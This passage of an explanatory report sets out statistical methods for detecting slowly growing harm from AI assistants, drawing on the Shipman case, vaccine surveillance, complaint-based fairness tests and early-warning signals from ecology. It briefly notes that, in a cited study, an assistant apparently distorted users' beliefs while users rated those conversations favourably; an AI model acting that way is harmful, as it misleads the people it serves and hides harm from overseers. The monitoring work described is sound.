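The gap between week 22 and week 50 exaggerates the advantage, because any alarm sounds earlier if it is made more sensitive. A fair comparison needs two rules that give false alarms equally often. Statisticians compare them by the average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. SAS, a statistical software company, describes choosing *h* and *k* so that this number is large while nothing has changed and small after a real shift. A standard factory chart, with limits three standard deviations either side of the average, gives a false alarm about once in 370 readings, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*. For weekly counts, that is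 about once in seven years.

The next table gives approximate figures for the invented example with *k* at 90, on the assumption that the counts vary only by chance.

| Decision limit *h* | Average time between false alarms | Alarm on the noise-free path |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Less than a year | Week 17 |
| 20 | About 8 years | Week 20 |
| 30 | About 75 years | Week 21 |
| 40 | About 750 years | Week 22 |

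Raising the limit *h* by 10 makes false alarms about ten times rarer and delays the alarm by only one to three weeks, because the sum is growing quickly by then. Lowering *k* has a limited effect because the regulator would also have to raise *h* to keep false alarms equally rare. With *k* at 85, the sum would start to grow in week 7 instead of week 13, but *h* would have to be about 74, and the alarm would come in week 20.

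By the same calculation, the level trigger at 120 would give a false alarm about once in a thousand years, so the two rules have roughly the same false alarm rate. But the noise-free path overstates how late the level trigger would go off. In practice, one unusually high count would probably set it off around week 35. Noise would also set off the cumulative sum earlier, but only by perhaps a week or two. The cumulative sum's real advantage is therefore about 15 weeks rather than 28, which is still more than half of the 25 weeks the regulator needs to respond.

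In practice, neither rule would go centuries without a false alarm, because real counts vary for reasons other than chance. If the standard deviation were 15 instead of 9, the level trigger would give a false alarm about every five years and the cumulative sum about every three and a half. Slow, harmless fluctuations are a particular problem for the cumulative sum because it adds up small deviations. An exam season that kept the count at 95 for eight weeks would set it off, even though the count never came near 120.

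Hospitals have the same difficulty, since a surgeon who takes on sicker patients will lose more of them. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (2000) addresses this using data on heart surgery, in which 461 patients (6.6 percent) died within 30 days. In a risk-adjusted chart, a death raises the sum more if the patient had a good chance of survival than if the patient was already very ill. An AI regulator could compare each week's count with the number expected from that week's mix of subjects, so that a busy week for relationship advice wouldn't look like a change in the assistant.

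### Weighted averages and sequential tests

Another way to use past readings is an exponentially weighted average, in which older readings count for less and less:

*z*(*t*) = *λx*(*t*) + (1 − *λ*)*z*(*t* − 1)

With *λ* at 0.2, this week's count has a weight of 20 percent, last week's 16 percent and the one before that about 13 percent. The averaging reduces the standard deviation from 9 to 3. A limit of 92 is then four standard deviations above the baseline, and the average crosses it in week 19 on the noise-free path. False alarms due to chance would again be centuries apart, so the two methods perform about equally well in this example. The weighted average is easier to explain because it is still a number of conversations per week.

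The sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses, for example that the true average is 80 or that it is 100. After each reading, the statistician calculates how probable the data so far would be under each hypothesis and divides the probability under 100 by the probability under 80. If the ratio gets high enough, the test ends in favor of 100, and if it gets low enough, in favor of 80. For counts like these, the logarithm of the ratio changes each week by an amount proportional to *x*(*t*) − 89.6, so the rule above, a cumulative sum with *k* at 90, is almost exactly this test, restarted whenever the evidence favors the lower average. When the sum reaches 40, the recent counts are thousands of times more probable at an average of 100 than at 80.

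Running an ordinary significance test every week makes false alarms likely, because each test is another chance of error. With a 5 percent error rate and independent weekly tests, the probability of at least one false alarm within a year is 93 percent. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, warn that even people whose performance is entirely as expected "will eventually look odd just by chance" if someone tests them often enough. A sequential test uses limits that account for the repeated looks at the data.

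### Harold Shipman's patients

Spiegelhalter and Best wrote about Harold Shipman, an English family doctor. A public inquiry found that he had murdered at least 215 patients, and probably 45 more, over more than two decades. No single death looked suspicious enough to stop him, since most victims were elderly and died at home. The inquiry asked statisticians whether the number of deaths among his patients could have exposed him.

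The data were the death certificates that Shipman had signed for people who died at home or in his practice. Richard Baker, a professor commissioned to review the case, compared their number each year with the number expected from other local doctors. By 1998 the excess among patients aged 65 or over was 175 women and 49 men, almost exactly the number of victims of that age whom the inquiry later confirmed. The statisticians then ran a sequential test on the same data, as if they had been monitoring the deaths at the time. The test compared the hypothesis that Shipman's patients died at the expected rate with the hypothesis that they died at twice that rate.

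The alarm would have sounded in 1985, 13 years before Shipman's arrest. *Witness Statement of Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter* (Spiegelhalter, 2024) estimates that this would have been after only about 40 deaths, with a very low error rate, and that it might have saved more than 200 people. The inquiry's count suggests slightly fewer. A woman Shipman killed in January 1986 was victim number 65, which leaves just under 200 people killed after 1985. Either figure is a strong argument for adding up small deviations.

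However, nobody could have run the test in 1985, because nobody collected death rates for individual doctors. A retrospective test on one known murderer also can't show how many innocent doctors would have set off the alarm. To find out, Aylin, Best and colleagues (2003), in *Following Shipman*, applied cumulative sums to annual deaths among the patients of 1,009 family doctors between 1993 and 1999. Even after they adjusted for patients' ages, the death rates varied more than 30-fold, so they widened the range they treated as normal.

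Twelve doctors, including Shipman, crossed the alarm threshold, and 33 did at a more sensitive setting. Most of the other 11 in the stricter test had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their figures. If the stricter test had flagged the same share of the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales, almost 300 innocent doctors would have come under suspicion in seven years. Shipman didn't clearly stand out from the rest. According to Spiegelhalter's second *Witness Statement* (2025), some other doctors had higher death rates.

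In most of these false alarms, deaths really were more frequent than expected, and a stricter limit would have removed few of the alarms without also missing Shipman. An investigation distinguished him from the others by finding an innocent explanation for them and none for him. Trend alarms for AI will also need investigation, because they can show that severe conversations have become more common but not that the assistant is the reason.

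The alarm's timing also depends on when the data starts. With records from 1993 onward, it would have come only about 18 months before anyone raised concerns, according to evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry into the deaths of babies at a hospital in Chester. Patients have also registered with a practice instead of one doctor since 2004, so a murderous doctor's figures would be mixed with those of colleagues. A company that reports one average for all its products would similarly dilute the figures for a harmful one.

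NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025) describes a cumulative sum system that English maternity services are now introducing for routine use. The system gives an amber signal at 95 percent confidence that the rate of adverse events has doubled, and a red one at 99 percent. After a red signal the chart returns to zero so that it can detect further trouble, but NHS England's *MOSS chart interpretation guide* (2025) cautions that this reset doesn't mean anyone has solved the problem.

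### Vaccine safety and errors that more data can't cure

The test in the Shipman case required a specific alternative, a doubled death rate. When a new vaccine comes into use, nobody knows how large a side effect might be, so the US Food and Drug Administration often uses a variant called the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT.

At regular intervals, say once a month, analysts count the cases of an illness in the weeks after vaccination and compare them with the number expected if the vaccine had no effect. They then find the rate that best fits the data and calculate how much more probable the data are at that rate than at the expected one. If they expected 10 cases and found 20, the data are about 47 times as probable at the doubled rate. This comparison favors the best-fitting rate because analysts choose it after seeing the data, and repeating the comparison every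 month adds chances for a false alarm. To compensate, before the program starts, they simulate up to a million histories in which the vaccine is harmless, note the highest ratio each history reaches, and set the alarm limit so that only 5 percent of histories exceed it.

This keeps false alarms at 5 percent if the expected number is right, but often it isn't. Vaccinated people may be older or frailer than the comparison group, or may see doctors more often and so receive more diagnoses. Statisticians call this systematic error, and more data makes it worse in one respect, because the estimate becomes more precise around the wrong value.

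*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2022) measured the problem with negative controls, which are outcomes that a vaccine can't plausibly cause. The researchers used American health records on the H1N1 flu vaccine from September 2009 to May 2010, with 93 negative controls, including bruised toes and hepatitis C. Any apparent effect of the vaccine on these outcomes must come from the method. The spread of these false effects shows how wrong the method tends to be, and the researchers raised the alarm limit accordingly.

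They tested two ways of estimating the expected number. The historical comparison used the previous year's rates, adjusted for age and sex. The other compared the 28 days after vaccination with other periods in the same people's lives. The table gives the share of harmless outcomes that set off an alarm over nine monthly checks. The target was 5 percent.

| Correction | Historical comparison | Same people at other times |
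|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| For repeated looks only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| For systematic error only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| For both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

With the historical comparison, correcting for systematic error helped more than correcting for repeated looks. This matters for AI because a comparison with earlier years is often the only one available. The results also support following the same people over time, because that design needed almost no correction here.

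In the researchers' simulations, the correction often increased missed alarms as it reduced false ones. They couldn't measure this in the real data because they had no outcomes that the vaccine was known to cause. The correction also assumes that the error for the outcome of interest resembles the errors for the negative controls, which they call a "leap of faith". They reply that the usual practice of assuming the error is exactly zero requires more faith.

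Nobody seems to have built a set of negative controls for AI harm, but building one wouldn't be difficult. A regulator could track how often the rating model finds severe disempowerment in conversations about unit conversion or spreadsheet formulas, where there should be almost none. If that figure rose along with the main count, the rating model would be the likely cause.

### Reports from the people affected

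The methods so far need a count and an expected count. When people complain about a system, nobody knows how many others had the same experience and kept quiet. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows how a sequential test of such reports can still help determine whether one group of people is suffering disproportionately.

Their test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the system's users. Suppose teenagers are 10 percent of an assistant's users. The database administrator chooses a factor, *β*, and the test raises an alarm once there is enough evidence that teenagers file more than *β* times 10 percent of the reports. If *β* is 1.75, the threshold is 17.5 percent.

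Over-representation could mean that teenagers suffer more harm or just that they complain more readily. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the number of reports divided by the number of actual harms. The administrator has to assume that no group's ratio exceeds the average by more than some factor, *b*. It follows that:

relative risk ≥ *β* / *b*

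The relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. In the researchers' example, *β* is 1.75 and no group over-reports by more than 25 percent, so *b* is 1.25 and the relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4. This means the group experiences harm at least 40 percent more often than average. This result depends on whether 1.25 is right, which can't be checked from the reports alone. The basic version of the test also assumes that the reports are independent and that their mix doesn't change over time, although the researchers say this can be relaxed.

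They tried three versions of the test and favor one that works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that a group is not over-represented. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and wins whenever a report comes from the group. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are no better than fair, so the chance that the gambler ever multiplies the stake by 100 is at most 1 percent. The administrator can therefore check the winnings after every report without raising the overall error rate.

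#### Heart inflammation after Covid vaccination

The researchers first replayed reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, from the American database of vaccine side effects. They split people into 29 groups by age and sex and allowed a 10 percent chance of any false alarm. With *β* at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021. With *β* at 3, it flagged them after 80 reports, on April 5. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports with *β* at 2 and 302 with *β* at 3, both in May, the month regulators authorized the vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds.

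Later studies confirmed that young men were the group most affected, so the test had identified the right group from only a few reports. But the researchers knew to look at myocarditis. A monitor in early 2021 would have had to pick it out from all the other possible side effects, or wait for doctors to publish the first cases.

#### Mortgage refusals

The second, harder experiment used about 183,000 applications that three large American lenders had refused in 2019, and 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. A refusal counted as a harm if the applicant had a healthy level of debt relative to income. No complaints database existed, so the researchers simulated who would complain. In one version, people with healthy finances were the most likely to report a refusal. In another, everyone reported. In the last, people with the worst finances were the most likely to report, so many complaints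 came from people the lender may have had good reason to refuse.

| Who reports most | Reports before first alarm, *β* = 1.2 | True relative risk | Reports before first alarm, *β* = 1.8 | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| People with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

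These figures are the betting test's averages over 100 random orderings of the reports. In every row, the group that the test flagged first was worse off than average. Raising *β* from 1.2 to 1.8, which demands stronger over-representation, multiplied the number of reports needed by 11 to 26. Dai and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a low value and raising it over time.

When the assumption about reporting fails, the test can flag groups that face little extra risk on average. In one simulation, complaints came mainly from people with poor finances, and a faster, less rigorous version of the test with *β* at 1.6 raised an alarm after 271 reports. The groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. One group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average, so the formula guaranteed only a relative risk of at least 1.6 / 2.7, or about 0.6, which is no evidence of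 extra harm.

A more basic limitation for cumulative AI harm is that the test detects unequal harm rather than growing harm. If an assistant became twice as harmful to everyone, each group's share of the reports would stay the same and no alarm would sound. The test also depends on people noticing the harm, and users in the Claude study gave a thumbs up to most of the conversations that seemed to have distorted their beliefs.

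An administrator could also group people by model version or hours of use per day instead of by demographics. If people on a new version made up 20 percent of users but 40 percent of complaints, the company would have reason to investigate that version, even without knowing how many people had kept quiet. Grouping people this way would bring the test closer to detecting change over time, and a company could start with the complaints it already receives.

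### A baseline that learns the drift

All these rules compare new readings with an expected value, and they fail if the expected value moves with the harm. Many monitoring systems use a rolling baseline, such as the average of the previous 12 weeks, because it adapts automatically to growth in use and other harmless changes, but it adapts just as well to harmful ones.

In the invented example, the average of the previous 12 weeks is always 5.2 below the current expected count, whether that count is 100 or 160, the harm limit. A cumulative sum that ignored the first 10 above this baseline would stay at zero on the noise-free path and miss the whole rise, even while working as designed.

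A longer window only partly helps. With 26 weeks, the gap is 10.8, so the sum would eventually grow by 0.8 a week and take about a year longer to reach 40. A rolling baseline is useful for catching sudden jumps, such as the effect of a faulty update. For slow harm, the regulator also needs a fixed baseline, which it should change only for a stated reason. Changing it is particularly risky just after an alarm, because if staff investigate, find nothing and recalculate the baseline from recent data, the new baseline will include the unexplained rise.

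### Publicity and new instruments

A monitor based on reports can also raise an alarm when public attention has increased but harm has not. Suppose the 80 a week were complaints instead of rated conversations. A documentary that prompted 25 percent more people to complain would raise the count to 100, and the cumulative sum would reach its limit in four weeks. The alarm might then generate more publicity and more reports.

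The test that Dai and colleagues propose has some protection against this, because publicity that doubles everyone's reports leaves each group's share unchanged. But publicity aimed at one group could still set off a false alarm. If a campaign among parents doubled the number of reports about teenagers, their share would rise from 10 percent to about 18 percent (20 out of 110). Teenagers would then be over-represented by a factor of 1.82, which passes the 1.75 threshold, even if none of them were worse off. A regulator could check for this by looking at complaints that the harm shouldn't affect, such as billing problems. If teenagers' billing complaints also doubled, the campaign would be the more likely explanation.

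Counting rated conversations avoids relying on people's willingness to complain, but the count can change with the rater. If a company switched to a new rating model that classed 15 percent more conversations as severe, the count would go from 80 to 92. That would add 2 a week to the sum, and the alarm would sound 20 weeks later, long after most people had forgotten the switch. A more lenient model would be worse, because it could cancel out a year of real growth.

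Running both raters side by side would reveal the jump, but small changes to the same rater can go unnoticed. It would therefore also help to keep a fixed archive of a few thousand conversations and rate it again every month. Because the conversations stay the same, any change in their ratings comes from the rater.

By contrast, an update to the assistant itself may cause a real change in harm. The last week in which the cumulative sum was zero is a rough estimate of when the change began, and staff can compare it with release dates. When the drift is slow, the estimate is late. In the example, the estimate is week 12 but the rise started at week 0, so staff should also look at earlier releases.

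### Many indicators at once

False alarms add up when a regulator follows many harms, products and age groups. Spiegelhalter (2011), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, considers a system that monitored more than 200,000 indicators of excess mortality at once, where even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm on each would produce about 200 at every check.

Monitoring even a modest number of series can produce false alarms. The neonatal unit in Chester recorded between one and three deaths a year from 2010 to 2014 and then eight in 2015. Spiegelhalter calculates that the probability of eight or more was 0.008 if nothing had changed. The United Kingdom has about 150 neonatal units, so chance alone would produce about one such signal somewhere every year. The baseline is also uncertain because it rests on five years of small numbers. If the unit's true average was 3 deaths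 a year instead of the observed 2.4, the probability is 0.02 and chance would produce about three such signals a year.

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, is to divide the acceptable error rate by the number of series. For trend alarms, this adds little delay. Each increase of 10 in *h* makes false alarms ten times rarer, so a regulator with 100 series like the one in the example could raise *h* from 40 to 60 and have no more false alarms in total than with one series. On the noise-free path, the alarm would come in week 25 instead of week 22. Dai and colleagues also found that the correction delayed their tests only a little.

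Strict limits can miss harm where the numbers are small. England's health care regulator designed its hospital monitoring to pick up only clear outliers, because it couldn't have handled the number of signals otherwise. That system didn't flag the deaths in Chester in 2015 or 2016. An early version of the new maternity system, which covers only full-term births and has lower thresholds, would have given a local alert there around August or September 2015.

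Dividing the error rate also doesn't deal with mistakes that all the indicators share. If one AI model rates the conversations for 100 indicators, a single update to that model can raise dozens of them together, and limits based on chance variation don't account for this. When many unrelated indicators go off in the same month, staff should check the rating model before they look for a harm.

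## Early-warning signals of tipping points

The alarms described so far go off when harm grows. But if AI erodes a society's resilience, as Kasirzadeh and Bales suggest it might, measured harm could stay flat until a shock causes a collapse. Ecologists have looked for a warning in how quickly a system recovers from small disturbances. In some systems, recovery slows before an abrupt change, and ordinary records may contain signs of the slowdown.

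### A lake that turns murky

In a clear, shallow lake, light reaches the bottom and plants grow there. The plants hold the mud in place and take up nutrients that algae would otherwise use, which keeps the water clear. When fertilizer runs off nearby fields, the plants limit the growth of algae, so the lake may look much the same for years. But past a certain level of nutrients, the algae block enough light to kill the plants. With the plants gone, the mud comes loose and the algae get more nutrients, so the lake quickly turns murky.

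A critical transition is an abrupt shift to a different state after gradual pressure. For example, runoff can turn a clear lake murky and cause it to lose its plants. Reducing the runoff to just below the level at which the lake turned may not bring the plants back, because the murky water keeps them from growing. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) explains that managers typically have to reduce the pressure well below the original threshold. Ecologists call this hysteresis, and it is the main reason to want a warning before the shift.

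As a system nears a tipping point, it recovers more slowly from disturbances, which is called critical slowing down. The usual picture is a ball in a bowl, where the bottom of the bowl is a lake's clear state. A storm that stirs up mud pushes the ball up the side, and the slope brings it back. As nutrients build up, the bowl becomes shallower and the ball takes longer to return. At the tipping point, no slope is left to bring it back.

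### What slower recovery does to the data

A simple model shows what to look for:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *a* *x*(*t*) + noise

Here *x*(*t*) is the distance from the normal state, and *a* is the share of a disturbance that remains after one time step. The noise represents new disturbances, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *s*. A disturbance shrinks by half in one step if *a* is 0.5, and in six to seven steps if *a* is 0.9.

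When recovery is slow, new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded, so they pile up. At each step the variance becomes *a*² times its old value plus *s*². It settles where these balance:

variance = *s*² / (1 − *a*²)

| *a* | Steps until half of a disturbance is gone | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 *s*² |
| 0.7 | About 2 | 1.96 *s*² |
| 0.9 | Between 6 and 7 | 5.26 *s*² |
| 0.99 | About 69 | 50.3 *s*² |

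The variance roughly quadruples as *a* goes from 0.5 to 0.9, although the disturbances are no larger. Each reading also becomes more like the one before it. The lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between successive readings, measures this similarity and equals *a* in this model.

Variance is the less reliable of the two signs. If the disturbances doubled in size while *a* stayed at 0.5, the variance would be 5.33 *s*², almost the same as if recovery had slowed. A lake with wilder weather could show that increase without being closer to a tipping point. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes warn that many ecosystems are probably in this situation as the climate becomes more variable.

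### From a record to an alarm

The first step is to remove slow trends and seasonal cycles from the record, usually by fitting a smooth curve and keeping the differences from it. Otherwise a steady rise alone would make successive readings look alike. But a curve that follows the data too closely also removes the slow fluctuations the analyst is looking for.

The analyst then calculates the autocorrelation and variance within a window, often half the length of the record. Repeating the calculation as the window moves forward one reading at a time produces a series for each indicator. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend at least 30 to 50 readings per window. Even with 50, an estimate of *a* has a standard error of about 0.12 when the true value is 0.5, so a rise to 0.6 could easily be chance.

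The readings also have to be close together. If 90 percent of a disturbance remains after a day, 48 percent remains after a week and only 4 percent after a month. Monthly readings would show almost no correlation from one to the next, even if recovery had slowed considerably.

Finally, the analyst tests whether the indicators are rising, usually with Kendall's tau. This is the share of all pairs of values in the series that rise from the earlier value to the later one, minus the share that fall. A series that always rises scores 1, and one with no overall trend scores about 0. Because neighboring windows share nearly all their data, however, even random wandering can look like a trend, and a standard significance test would be misleading. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012), the autocorrelation of a simulated stable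 population had a tau of 0.7. It is safer to simulate many stable systems and see how often they produce a trend as strong as the observed one.

### The Peter Lake experiment

The best field evidence for these signals comes from Peter Lake in the United States, where Carpenter, Cole and colleagues deliberately caused a shift (*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, 2011). The lake had 39 adult largemouth bass and was dominated by small plankton-eating fish. Between July 2008 and July 2009 the researchers added 42 more bass. The bass then bred, and by late August 2009 there were about 1,280 young. Small fish became scarcer and hid near the shore, larger plankton animals spread, and the amount of algae began to swing up and down. By August 2010 the lake resembled a neighboring bass-dominated lake that the researchers had left alone for comparison.

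Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every five minutes. In parts of 2009 and the first half of 2010, the variance of chlorophyll was much higher in Peter Lake than in the other lake, its autocorrelation was close to 1, and its rate of recovery was close to zero. These signs appeared more than a year before the shift was complete. Both lakes had the same weather, so weather is unlikely to explain the difference.

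The researchers measured the lead time of more than a year to the end of the shift, and the food web was already reorganizing when the signals appeared. The experiment was not designed to test whether anyone could still have stopped the shift at that point. The warning came similarly late in the fishery model of Biggs, Carpenter and Brock.

Carpenter and colleagues also say they created ideal conditions. They applied the pressure slowly, sampled often, had a comparison lake and knew from earlier experiments what to expect. The method requires intense, continuous monitoring, which Carpenter acknowledges may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*).

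### Nine lakes without an experimenter

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested the signals on routine monitoring records from nine lakes, including Windermere in England and Lake Kinneret in Israel, in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. They first identified which lakes had been through a critical transition. To qualify, the plankton had to change abruptly both over time and in response to environmental conditions, have two distinct typical levels, and show some hysteresis. Plant and animal plankton were counted separately, and only four of the resulting 18 cases qualified. Several other lakes had changed suddenly, but apparently in ways that critical slowing down would not precede.

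The researchers then tested the signals on 44 series of plankton data that led up to a transition and 242 that did not. The most successful method combined data from several kinds of plankton. It classified 59 percent of cases correctly with monthly data and 71 percent with yearly data, but the margins of error were so wide that both results are compatible with guessing. The classic method, which follows one kind of plankton through a moving window, was right only 29 percent of the time with yearly data. These results overstate the signals' accuracy, because the researchers had picked the data treatment that worked best for each method on the lakes that did shift.

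A machine-learning model trained on simulated tipping points had the most lopsided results. One version correctly identified 92 percent of the transitions in monthly data but only 20 percent of the stable series, because it predicted a transition for nearly every series. With its input data scaled differently, the model correctly identified 77 percent of the stable series but only 12 percent of the transitions.

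### Detections against false alarms

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between detecting transitions and avoiding false alarms. For every possible threshold, it plots the share of real transitions detected against the share of stable systems that trigger an alarm. A useless indicator gives a diagonal line because it flags both kinds of system equally often. A good indicator gives a curve that rises steeply at the left because it detects many transitions while raising few false alarms.

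The area under the curve summarizes this in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen system approaching a transition scores higher than a randomly chosen stable one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Boettiger and Hastings used such curves to measure how well rising variance works as a warning signal when the theory behind it is correct. They used records from a simulated population heading for collapse, water fleas in a laboratory tank, and an Antarctic ice core from before an ice age. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a tipping point. They then simulated 500 series from each model and checked how well variance distinguished the two sets.

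| Record | Transitions detected if 5% of stable systems set off an alarm | Stable systems that set off an alarm if 90% of transitions are detected |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population, 40 readings | 25% | 49% |
| Water fleas, 16 readings | 5% | 81% |
| Ice core, 121 readings | 5.4% | 93% |

Guessing would give 5 percent in the middle column and 90 percent in the last, so variance was close to useless for the water fleas and the ice core. Comparing how well the two models fit each series worked better in most cases. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, it detected 61 percent of transitions in the simulated population, 34 percent for the water fleas and all of them for the ice core. But the test favored this method, because the series came from the same two models it compared, and we wouldn't have the right equations for a real society.

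#### What one alarm is worth

The simulated population had about 90 percent detection with 50 percent false alarms. The chance that an alarm is correct at that setting also depends on how common real transitions are. Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000 communities and 10 percent of them are approaching a transition.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching a transition | 90 | 10 | 100 |
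| Stable | 450 | 450 | 900 |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 540 alarms are correct, so an alarm raises the probability of a transition from 10 percent to about 17 percent. That might justify measuring a community more closely, but hardly an expensive intervention. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since only 10 of the 460 communities without one, or about 2 percent, are approaching a transition.

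A stricter threshold that detected 25 percent of transitions and had a 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce 25 correct alarms and 45 false ones. That means 36 percent of alarms would be correct, but the regulator would miss 75 of the 100 transitions. If only 1 percent of communities were approaching a transition, less than 2 percent of alarms at the looser threshold would be correct.

Nobody knows the base rate of AI-driven transitions because no collection of societies has been through one. A regulator could therefore calculate how often its alarm goes off, but not how often the alarm would be right.

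### Studying only the systems that collapsed

Researchers often test early-warning signals on historical collapses, such as the ends of ice ages, but this can make the signals look better than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) demonstrates this using simulated populations that die out if they fall below a critical size. Conditions never changed, so no population was approaching a tipping point. Some still collapsed after a long enough run of bad luck.

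The researchers selected 266 simulated populations that had collapsed purely by chance and examined the data from just before each collapse. Rising variance and autocorrelation were more common in these populations than in the simulated populations as a whole. A population can reach the critical size by chance only if several bad steps follow one another closely. Those steps make successive readings similar and spread them further from the average, as critical slowing down does. Someone who studied only the collapses would therefore conclude that the signals worked, even though there had been no critical slowing down to detect.

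The remedy is to include systems that didn't collapse, as the Peter Lake experiment did with its second lake.

#### Students who stopped practicing

The same problem affects a recent attempt to find critical slowing down in human behavior. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.67 million answers from 9,401 school students who used an online mathematics program and stopped before finishing their practice. It calculated six indicators for each student, including autocorrelation and variability, and counted a warning when an indicator was more than two standard deviations from its previous average at least twice in a row. Of these students, 88.2 percent had a warning before they stopped.

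The researchers describe their sample as dropouts and include no comparison group, so the result doesn't show how many students who kept practicing would also have had a warning. Each of the six indicators had more than a hundred chances to produce an unusual value, so having at least one warning could be common among all students. Requiring two unusual values in a row does little to prevent false alarms, because successive values of an indicator are calculated from almost the same data.

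The timing is also weaker evidence than it appears. About 78 percent of the warnings came in the second half of a student's record, which the researchers take as a sign of critical slowing down. But their method uses a window of 50 problems, and the average student solved 178, so few warnings could occur in the first 28 percent of a typical record. If warnings were spread evenly over the rest, about 69 percent would still fall in the second half.

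The paper also treats false positives generously. About 14.5 percent of students had warnings only in the first half of their record. The paper says they did not drop out afterward, which is hard to reconcile with a sample of dropouts. The researchers compared scores before and after the warning in 1,021 such cases and found that 78 percent had changed by at least a quarter. They concluded that most of the apparent false positives were real signs of some other shift. In 59 percent of the cases, the scores had gone up.

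Critical slowing down can precede a change for the better, so this reading is possible. But if a warning counts as correct when a student quits, improves or gets worse, almost no outcome can count against it. The scores also measure distance from the average student, so many are close to zero, where a small move from 0.02 to 0.03 is a 50 percent rise. Only 29 percent of the changes were statistically significant. A school that used these warnings would know that something might change, but not whether the student needed help.

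#### A better test in people

Epileptic seizures have been a popular candidate for critical slowing down in humans. In *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019) examined 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 28 patients, who had 105 seizures in that time. They compared the hours before each seizure with the rest of the recording, a comparison the dropout study lacks. They also shuffled the seizure times to see how often a match would occur by chance.

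Only about one in seven of the roughly 1,650 recording sites passed this test, and at most of those the indicators pointed to faster recovery, not slower. After further checks, two or three patients still showed signs of slowing, at 1 to 2 percent of their recording sites. The indicators followed a strong daily rhythm, probably linked to sleep. Anyone looking at a few hours before one seizure could have mistaken part of that rhythm for a warning.

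### Honeybees and three separate questions

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, November 2026) separates three questions that earlier work often treated as one: whether the system can tip in a way that slowing down would precede, whether anyone could detect the signal in realistic data, and whether the signal distinguishes systems that will collapse from those that won't. It applies these questions to honeybee colonies, which can die out within a year or two of an infestation by parasitic mites.

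For the first question, they used three mathematical models of a bee colony. In each, the colony shrinks as more foraging bees die, and at a critical death rate it cannot sustain itself. The decline to zero is continuous, unlike the sudden drop in the lake example. Theory still predicts critical slowing down, so the answer was yes, at least in the models.

Detection was much harder. The researchers simulated a colony at ten death rates, from moderate to nearly fatal, and tested whether variance and autocorrelation rose as the death rate increased. With a year of data at each rate, they found no lasting, statistically significant signal, however often they sampled. They needed about 1,600 days of data at each rate, more than four years. Real colonies go through seasons and may die long before then.

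The researchers tested the signals on temperature data from ten real hives in northern Italy, recorded every 20 minutes from August to November 2018. Five colonies were infested with mites, and four of these collapsed. The other five received treatment and survived. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as theory predicts, but they rose in healthy hives too.

| Indicator | Area under the curve, daily averages | Area under the curve, 20-minute readings |
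|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

A fall in the average temperature was the simplest indicator and the best, but it was only modestly better than chance. At the threshold that best separated the hives on this measure, the 20-minute data set off an alarm in all ten. Ten hives are too few for precise figures, and a larger study might rank the indicators differently, but this result is no reason to prefer the sophisticated signals to a simple average.

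The choice of measurement was part of the problem. Hive temperature is easy to record, but in several hives it stayed steady while the number of bees fell, or dropped when the number of bees did not. The number of messages people send to an AI assistant could be just as poor a measure of how well they manage without one.

Proverbio and colleagues still see some value in warnings that are often wrong. If an alert comes a month early and the preventive step is cheap, a beekeeper may gain from acting on it.

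### Harm that gives no such signal

Critical slowing down occurs when a gradual change weakens whatever brings a system back to normal. Many harmful changes don't work like this.

Steady erosion without a tipping point is the most relevant case for AI. In the invented example from earlier sections, the expected number of severe conversations rises from 80 a week to 160 over 100 weeks. The weekly counts vary independently, so once the analyst removes the trend, a high week doesn't help predict the next one. The autocorrelation therefore stays near zero, although the harm has doubled. The variance would also double, from 80 to 160, but only because larger counts vary more, and an analyst who watched it might announce an approaching tipping point that didn't exist. An analyst who relied on autocorrelation would miss the harm altogether, whereas the cumulative sum would have detected it in week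 22.

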